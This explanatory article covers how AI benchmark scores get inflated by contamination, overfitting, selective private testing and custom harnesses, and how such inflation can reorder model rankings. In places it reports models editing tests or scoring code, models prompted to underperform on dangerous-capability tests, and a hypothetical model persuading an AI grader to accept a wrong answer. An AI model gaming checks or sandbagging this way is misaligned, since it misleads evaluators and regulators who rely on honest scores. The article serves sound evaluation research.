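# Rating AI benchmarks for resistance to gaming, and what the ratings do to model rankings

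## What a benchmark score measures and what it means to resist gaming

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, used to compare models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude), and buyers and regulators treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do. But a score can rise without the model becoming more capable, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. A benchmark's gaming resistance is how hard it is to raise a model's score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

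### From tasks to a leaderboard

In any benchmark run, the harness, which is the software around the model, gives the model a task along with any tools and limits, then collects the answer. The grader, which may be an answer key, a test program, a person or a second language model, determines whether the answer passes. The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed, and a leaderboard ranks models by score.

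*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a question-and-answer test. It has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers. Some 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the responses by comparing each final answer with the key, so that a decimal could match a fraction.

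In an agent test, the model has to complete a task. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) filtered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request and the whole codebase, and the model must write a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. At least one of those tests failed before the original developer's fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that the patch broke nothing else. The 2023 harness pasted some retrieved files into the prompt, while current harnesses let the model search the code and run commands. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists several successors that add other programming languages, images and longer tasks.

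A composite index boils several benchmarks down to one number per model. The simplest kind is a weighted average: Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the rulebook of a company that tests models, gives nine tests weights of 5% to 15% each. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, although Opus led only three of the nine tests. The other method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, fits a statistical model to many scores and estimates one capability figure for each AI model. Either way the single number hides a good deal. On the fitted index of the research group Epoch AI, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and lost to it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. (Newer models have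 since passed both.)

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' review of about 110 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface that served as a reference point for elevations. AI benchmarks stay useful for much less time. The best model in the first SWE-bench runs resolved 1.96% of the issues. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models were close to the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version that the field has since retired. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam was 13.4% at release, and Claude Opus 5.5 now gets 68% on a refined 1,000-question edition. Much of this is real progress, but some of it may reflect Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that human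 testing has long had the same problem, with coaching, teaching to the test and leaked questions.

### Five different faults

Contamination means that the model's training data contained the test questions, their answers or close paraphrases of them. It can happen by accident, because public tests are posted on web pages that end up in training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later.

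*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much leaked benchmark items can raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small open model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the first. The gain was very uneven. The score on a 2025 mathematics competition nearly doubled, from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another contest did not change. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so training on a few thousand leaked items produced more than half the improvement that came from eighty times as much clean data.

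Gaming is any choice by a developer, or action by a model during a test, that raises the score without improving the ability being tested. In 2025, for example, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard, which Meta disputed. NIST, the US standards agency, cites evaluators who saw models edit the tests or the scoring code to get a better score. For measurement purposes, NIST considers whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, not whether the model understood that it was cheating.

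*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates two ways a model can game a benchmark by whether the trick affects the model's knowledge of the right answer or the grading of the answer it submits. For example, a model with web access could answer the hummingbird question by finding the number in an online copy of the exam, which is runtime lookup. It could instead fool the grader by submitting a wrong number and persuading the grading model to accept it.

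Overfitting can happen without leaked questions or tricks at test time. A developer who builds forty versions of a model, scores them all on the same 200 questions and releases the highest scorer has partly selected for luck on those questions. If the developer keeps tuning this way, the gains stop carrying over to new questions of the same kind. Phan and colleagues therefore kept a set of questions private to check whether models do worse on it than on the public ones. Angulo and colleagues cite work on a related case, in which models scored well on new word problems that followed a familiar template, but often failed when researchers renamed the characters, changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They class this as a form of contamination, but it looks more like overfitting because no actual question leaked.

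Saturation is when the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. This can happen without any gaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on a security test called ExploitBench, so the next model could be far better and have little or no room to score higher. Index makers respond by replacing saturated tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the following month it cut 30 of the 70 physics questions in another test because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. Saturation and contamination also compound each other. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a test suffers from both, most of the useful information comes from the few questions that are still hard and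 that no model has seen.

Broken tasks are a separate problem, in which the test itself is at fault because its grader rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists complaints that the original SWE-bench had vague problem descriptions and unit tests so specific that a working fix could fail them. Artificial Analysis had to repair a coding test whose grader counted slow but correct code as a failure. When a project's tests are thin, a patch can pass without fixing the bug.

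Stanford HAI gives invalid-question rates from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The axis of the underlying chart reads "Precision@50", which suggests that the 42% is the share of bad questions among the 50 that a statistical filter found most suspicious. If so, the rate across the whole test would be much lower. Even a few broken tasks favour contaminated models, because a model that memorised a wrong answer key gets the point while an able model loses it.

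### Score, ability, inflation and noise

Angulo and colleagues open with two students who both score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had seen the answer key. The mark alone cannot tell them apart, and it helps to write down why:

score = ability + inflation + noise

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, supply most of the formal basis. Let *ŝ* be the observed score on a sample of questions, *s*<sub>B</sub> the score the model would get over the whole population of questions that the benchmark draws on, and *s*<sub>0</sub> its score on an ideal version with contamination removed as far as possible. They define the gap Δ = *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>. Adding and subtracting then gives an identity:

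*ŝ* = *s*<sub>0</sub> + (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) + (*ŝ* − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

The three terms are ability, inflation and noise. Song and colleagues have only contamination in mind for the middle one, but gaming and overfitting belong there too. The test is whether an error would average out over repeated runs and fresh samples of questions. If it would, it is noise. The lucky winner among forty versions keeps its advantage every time someone reruns the same 200 questions, so that advantage is inflation. (The formula takes the tasks as sound. Broken ones shift the scores on top of all this.)

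Noise is the easiest term to estimate. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is at most about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On GPQA Diamond, at 77% correct, that comes to 3 percentage points. When Epoch AI ran one open model on the test with different prompts and settings, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

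A model's ability always means its ability with a certain harness and budget. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. These differences aren't inflation if the evaluator reports the settings and treats every model alike. It is gaming when a developer runs its own model at maximum effort in a custom harness, compares it with a rival's default run, and presents the two as comparable.

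That leaves inflation, which can't be determined from the score alone. A gaming resistance rating is a judgement about how large inflation could get. Suppose a rater concludes that it could hardly exceed 2 points on one test but could reach 15 on another. Leaving noise aside, a score of 80 means an ability between 78 and 80 on the first test and between 65 and 80 on the second. If two models' scores differ by less than the width of that range, their order is open to doubt. Because the rating describes only how much inflation is possible, a poor rating doesn't imply that any particular model's score is inflated.

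A benchmark's rating depends partly on how the test is run. Angulo and colleagues point out that whether a model picks up answers during a test is specific to one run, with one model in one harness, and the benchmark's creators cannot vouch for runs they did not conduct. The same questions deserve a better rating when the model is offline than when it has a web browser.

### Relevance and reliability

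A test can resist gaming very well but lack relevance, meaning that the ability it measures does not matter for the purpose at hand. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy because it had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images that contained drains. Keeping the test images secret would not have fixed this problem. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for inferring general ability from a high score: the model has not trained on the test data, and it has learned the concept the test is about. Resistance to gaming mainly helps meet the first condition.

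Even an ungamed score on well-made tests may not show a buyer how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its own index.

A score is reliable if it repeats, which depends on the noise term. The 40 physics questions that Artificial Analysis kept are private, so they are hard to train on. But with only 40 questions, the standard error for a model at 72% could be as much as 7 points, and the top two models are 3 points apart. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so its standard error is a point or less, but anyone can download the questions and train on them.

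Some of the noise comes from the models themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. If a benchmark tests each question only once, its score will include some correct answers that the model can't give consistently.

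### Who uses the ratings

Song and colleagues note that benchmark scores now influence procurement and investment, and buyers often have to decide whether a small lead is worth the money. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about eight times as much per task on the Artificial Analysis index as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 3 points lower. Paying more makes sense only if those 3 points reflect a difference in ability, and a buyer who can't tell from the index's tests should run a trial on their own work.

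Index makers choose which tests to include and how much weight to give each. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40% in September 2026, expressly to make gaming harder, and in October raised the weight of tests with private questions or held-out answers to 60%. Evaluators who run the tests must decide whether to accept a result or close a loophole and run the test again. NIST also gives fairness as a reason to close loopholes, since they in effect penalise models that stick to the intent of the instructions.

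Governments must decide whether a score is reliable enough to carry legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, so a developer who wants to avoid that label benefits from a low score. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. In the formula, this is negative inflation, and a rating that only limits how far a score can rise does not protect a regulator against it.

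## When inflated scores change the order of models

A buyer choosing between two models mostly wants to know which is better, and inflated scores can still rank them correctly. Suppose model A would score 80 on a test if none of its questions had leaked, and model B would score 77. If the leaked questions add 10 points to each, the scores are 90 and 87. Anyone who compares A with an older model that wasn't trained on the leaked questions will overestimate progress, but A still beats B by 3 points. But if the leak adds 2 points to A and 6 to B, B beats A by 83 to 82.

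Write *a* for ability and *i* for inflation. Leaving noise aside, the weaker model B outscores A when

*i*<sub>B</sub> − *i*<sub>A</sub> > *a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>

In words, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one when the difference in their inflation exceeds the difference in their ability. So a badly inflated benchmark can still rank models correctly, and a slightly inflated one can get the order wrong. The condition also explains why a limit on inflation shows which leads are safe: if inflation on a test can't exceed *m* points, it can't by itself account for a lead of more than *m*. (This assumes that no model does badly on purpose.)

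The best models' scores are often very close. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting, but ties with its rivals at 62 at the next setting down. When scores are that close, inflating one model's score by a single point more than its rivals' is enough to decide which model ranks first.

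### Adding noise

If two models each get about 80% of 500 tasks right, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points. A model that is really 2 points better will therefore score lower in about one comparison in five. A lead must be about 5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

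This is too pessimistic if both models attempt the same 500 tasks, since an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. The uncertainty in the difference then depends on how often their results differ. If exactly one model succeeds on 10% of the tasks, and each model is the successful one in half of those cases, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. Calculating this requires task-by-task results, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

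Unequal inflation can mislead even when it is too small to meet the condition. Suppose model A is truly 3 points better than model B, and the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. With equal inflation, B comes out ahead 12% of the time. If B has 2 extra points of inflation, that rises to 35%. With 5 extra points it is 79%, and lengthening the test from 500 tasks to 2,000 raises it to 94%, because the standard error halves while the inflation stays the same.

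### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined a leaderboard on which some developers had far more chances to raise their scores than others. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports and games. Each model *i* gets a strength π<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

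P(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

The fit can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. Arena reports strengths on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The method assumes, among other things, that each model's results are an unbiased sample of how it performs.

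Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million of these battles and collected their own sample between January and March 2025. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once under false names without publishing most of the scores. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers saw no private variants from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

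Suppose Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and their scores differed only by luck. Each score would have a 2.28% chance of being more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 would be is 1 − 0.9772<sup>27</sup>, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores would be 2.0 standard errors too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
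|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

On the 500-task test, two standard errors is about 3.6 points, so a developer with 27 tries could expect to narrowly beat a rival whose model is 3 points better but who entered only once. The advantage is smaller if all the variants are tested on the same tasks, because their random errors are then partly shared. On Arena, each variant gets a different mix of prompts, opponents and voters, so the errors are mostly independent.

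Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score tends to select a better variant. If the true differences between variants are about as large as the noise, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. The other half is luck, which inflates the published score if that score uses the same votes that picked the winner.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

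Their simulation is weaker evidence. The paper gives the gain from testing 10 variants as about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from testing 20 as about 50 in another. The two figures can't both be right, and in any case the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

### Arena's reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* made the same objection to the simulation. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical Aya entries overlap, and attributed the gap between them to statistical noise.

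That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best of many scores is exploiting that noise. The 11-point figure fits the table above quite well. The best of 50 scores should be 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The two Aya-Vision-8B scores had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was closer to 11, and the best of 27 identical entries would have gained about 22 points. So the two sides' figures differ largely because of how many votes a variant has when the developer chooses.

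An extra 11 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.6%. No user would notice that difference, but it can still move the model up several places where scores are close together.

LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It added that large labs entered more because they build more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025. LMArena's initial response had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main point, that a vendor could enter dozens of models and publish only the best result.

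The rules LMArena (2025) published that May address part of the problem. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel before a release, the score now counts as "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. New votes help because the winner's luck won't carry over to them. But if the site pools them with 3,000 votes from before the release, 60% of the original excess remains. A developer that tests exactly 10 variants avoids the label, even though picking the best of 10 already inflates the score by about 1.5 standard errors.

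Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit the number of variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. The May 2025 rules require neither, but they commit the site to listing retired models publicly and releasing all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so outsiders can at least recompute the ranking.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena was different from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would not have fixed this problem. Voters may really have preferred the customized version's answers, in which case its score was accurate for that version but misleading for anyone who downloaded the public one. Arena added the public version to the leaderboard separately.

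### Unequal access to the test's data

Arena also gave some developers much more data to train on. A developer that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt the model receives, while developers whose models are hosted by a third party could request only 20% of the data from their battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, against 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, which differs little from the researchers' total of 38.6% when the 8.9% they list separately for fully open-source models is included.

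Training on old Arena prompts helps a model win future votes because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of that data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o choosing between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

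| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell slightly. This looks a lot like overfitting, although training on real users' prompts may also have made the model more useful to similar users. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, wrongly describes the result as a doubling of Arena scores, but as LMArena pointed out, no human voted in this experiment. ArenaHard normally ranks models much as Arena does, with a correlation of 98.6%, but this may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena prompts.

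The order can change even without inflation. Singh and colleagues simulated a contest among four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through. When they retired one model at the halfway point, the final ranking of all four differed from the ranking when they kept it in, because the retired model's record reflected mostly the first kind of task. They also found that Arena had in effect stopped showing visitors 205 of 243 public models, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

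### One benchmark, two setups

The order of models can also change with the harness they run in. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

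In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable at 97.72% without naming the harness. That is far above its standard score, so it probably also comes from an adapted harness.

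| Comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the standard harness | 70.3% | 79% | Fable by 8.7 points |
| Both at the score on the results page | 100% | 97.72% | Astra by 2.3 points |
| Astra adapted, Fable standard | 100% | 79% | Astra by 21 points |

The rank-change condition explains why the order changes between the first two rows if we substitute the gain from a harness for inflation. Adaptation added 29.7 points to Astra's score and, on the reading above, 18.7 to Fable's. The difference of 11 points is larger than Fable's lead of 8.7, so Astra moves ahead. In the third row only one model gets the gain from adaptation, so a buyer can learn very little from the 21-point lead.

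Adapting a harness isn't always cheating. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what went wrong when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two features, one that keeps the reasoning between moves and one (compaction) that summarises old material so that less of it is lost. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Neither feature contains any information about the games, and people who use the model in OpenAI's products get both.

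ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the version before 6.2, accepts two questions as legitimate: how models compare through the same minimal interface, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second, and the adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and says it will label them, but quoting only one still causes problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the era of AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability, based on the 99.9%. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% would also mix two setups. Through the minimal interface, the score still rose very substantially,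 from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Even a shared harness can favour one company's models if it removes something that another company's models depend on more. ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the way to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also describes a dispute over whether that setup relied on an older OpenAI-style interface without some of the newer features. If so, the missing features could account for part of Fable's 8.7-point lead.

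However, scores saturate in the adapted harness. Across six effort settings, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. With scores this close to 100%, a 2.3-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra is weak evidence that it is the better player.

Some harnesses do much more than restore a model's memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. Some of that score comes from selection, because the researchers took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. For their Claude entry, which scored about 99%, they reran such games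 with a stronger model. A rater should ask whether a harness would also help with other work. Keeping a model's reasoning between steps clearly would. The value of a method built around this kind of game is harder to judge, and its developers would need to show results on other tasks.

The same problem has come up in coding. Reiter cites Alejandro Cuadron, a researcher who ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported with its own setup. Reiter accepts that OpenAI's choices may have been defensible, but argues that they made comparisons with other systems on the leaderboard meaningless.

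### Why rankings often survive

There is a good case for trusting model rankings more than the scores behind them. The best-known advocate of this view is Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. His explanation is that a model's exact score often fails to carry over to a new dataset, but the order of the models often does, which is enough for picking the better of two methods.

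The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network's victory on it in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, and researchers spent years competing on the same test images. By the end of the decade, many people suspected that the scores reflected overfitting. In 2019, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by running existing models on a new test set, which they built by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

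Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one extra point on the new one. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the most years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder and that overfitting explained little of the drop. The study is good evidence that years of open competition on one test need not inflate scores much. It is weaker evidence of what happens to a ranking when the inflation is large.

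Language models are harder to compare because their developers choose their own training data. A developer can train a model on many exam-style questions without ever using the real test questions, which gives it an advantage over a model without that practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt don't regard this as misconduct. To correct for the advantage, they gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing it.

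Before this step equalized preparation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones that had used similar amounts of computing power, both on MMLU and on the GSM8K word problems. Afterward, most of that advantage disappeared. The newer models had been ahead largely because they were better prepared for this kind of test. Inflation changes the order only when it differs between models, and equal preparation brings the difference from this source close to zero, though it doesn't reveal what any model would score with no practice.

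The remedy only works on models that an evaluator can train. Evaluators can train any model with downloadable weights, but they can train the leading commercial models only as far as the developers allow. The remedy also doesn't correct for memorising the actual answers, running in a better harness or looking up solutions during a coding test.

Hardt's reassurance is most convincing when competitors have similar opportunities to inflate their scores. Opportunities were nearly equal on ImageNet, since most entrants trained on the same public images and faced the same test. They were less equal on Chatbot Arena, where one company tried 27 variants while others tried one, and some companies saw many times more of the prompts than others. Even Hardt and his coauthors found in their study that unequal practice had distorted comparisons until they corrected for it.

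Similar overall rankings are also less reassuring for models with close scores. Researchers often measure how well two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. If only the top two of 20 models swap places, the correlation is still above 0.998, but a buyer who used the inflated scores to choose between those two would pick the wrong one.

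## Testing whether models have already seen the questions

If some models trained on more of a benchmark's questions than others, the wrong model can rank first, so an auditor needs to find out which models trained on them. The most direct way is to search the training data, but most leading developers keep that data secret. Auditors of their models have to infer contamination from how the models behave.

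### Searching the training data

An overlap search looks for passages that appear in both a benchmark and the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one that the developers of a family of open models ran. They split every benchmark question into runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), stored the runs in an index, and searched for them in each training document. They used eight tokens instead of the usual five because longer runs produce fewer false matches. A short phrase like "which of the following is" appears in many unrelated documents.

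The developers scanned their data for questions from 208 benchmarks. The worst part, a collection of reasoning examples, had a match in 0.026% of its documents. Even that small share of ten million documents would be 2,600, about one for every question in Humanity's Last Exam. It would be more useful to know what share of each benchmark's questions appeared in the data. The developers removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so anyone who tests these models on the other 190 can't assume the matches were removed.

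A long match is good evidence that the model was exposed to the question, though not that it learned the answer. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because the search misses reworded questions. *K2-Horizon* says a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found".

This is because changing one word breaks up to eight runs of eight words. A 39-word question contains 32 such runs, so replacing every eighth word, four in all, leaves none intact. The problem and its answer stay the same, so a model that learned the reworded version can use it to answer the original.

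Searching by meaning finds more duplicates. Software can convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to search the training data of Olmo, an open model. For each benchmark problem, the researchers checked whether any of the 100 closest matches was the same problem in other words. Every dataset they searched contained reworded duplicates of problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Published cleaning methods removed few of the duplicates the researchers had confirmed.

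Deciding what counts as a leak is harder, though. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that tolerates changed words, lists 36 benchmark items that only the inexact search flagged. One of the matches that a manual check labelled "semantic contamination" explains the difference between direct and alternating current. Any physics textbook explains that too, and a model that learned it from a textbook has learned physics rather than seen a leaked question.

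With closed models, an auditor can search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked up 513 questions from the MMLU exam. They flagged the 13.8% for which the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. These questions are easy to find online, but the percentage is the same for every model, so it can't show which models were trained on them. The paper also estimates that contamination added about 4 points to scores, but this comes from multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the size of the effect is largely an assumption.

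### The GPQA paraphrases in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soofi S answered 43.4% of GPQA Diamond's 198 science questions correctly, compared with 33.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to the reasoning-heavy data in the later part of training.

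That data also included reworded GPQA questions. To teach the model exam formats, the team had added a small dataset called QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the pool for that phase. It was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks and no test questions, but GPQA has no practice questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains that all of GPQA's test material is labeled "train" by default on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and the team's software used that label to identify practice questions.

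Outsiders found the problem in the data the consortium had disclosed, and the team documented it in a corrected report. The model's GPQA Diamond score had climbed from 32.3% to 43.4% during training, but the rise didn't look suspicious because it was gradual and scores on other tests were rising too. An audit found test questions from three more benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model. The team dropped GPQA, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and reported that the ranking didn't change.

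Soofi S leads Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, which is 19 questions, or about two standard errors. If the leak caused the entire rise in Soofi S's score during training, the model would have scored 32.3% without it, slightly below Nemotron. Some of the rise was probably real, but only retraining without the leaked questions would show how much.

The Decoder also reports that the company ellamind confirmed the results on its own withheld questions. This evidence is useful but not independent, because ellamind belongs to the consortium. To prevent a repeat, Droste and colleagues now check training data for text that overlaps with the test questions. This check would catch the original GPQA questions if run before the rewording, but it could miss many of the paraphrases if run after. If a company that keeps its training data secret made the same mistake, outsiders could not search the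 data to find it.

### Marker strings

A benchmark's creators can make leaks easier to spot by putting a marker, often called a canary string, in every test file. The marker is a random sequence, such as 32 hexadecimal digits, that would not occur elsewhere by chance. A developer can discard any document that contains the marker, and an auditor can search open training data for it.

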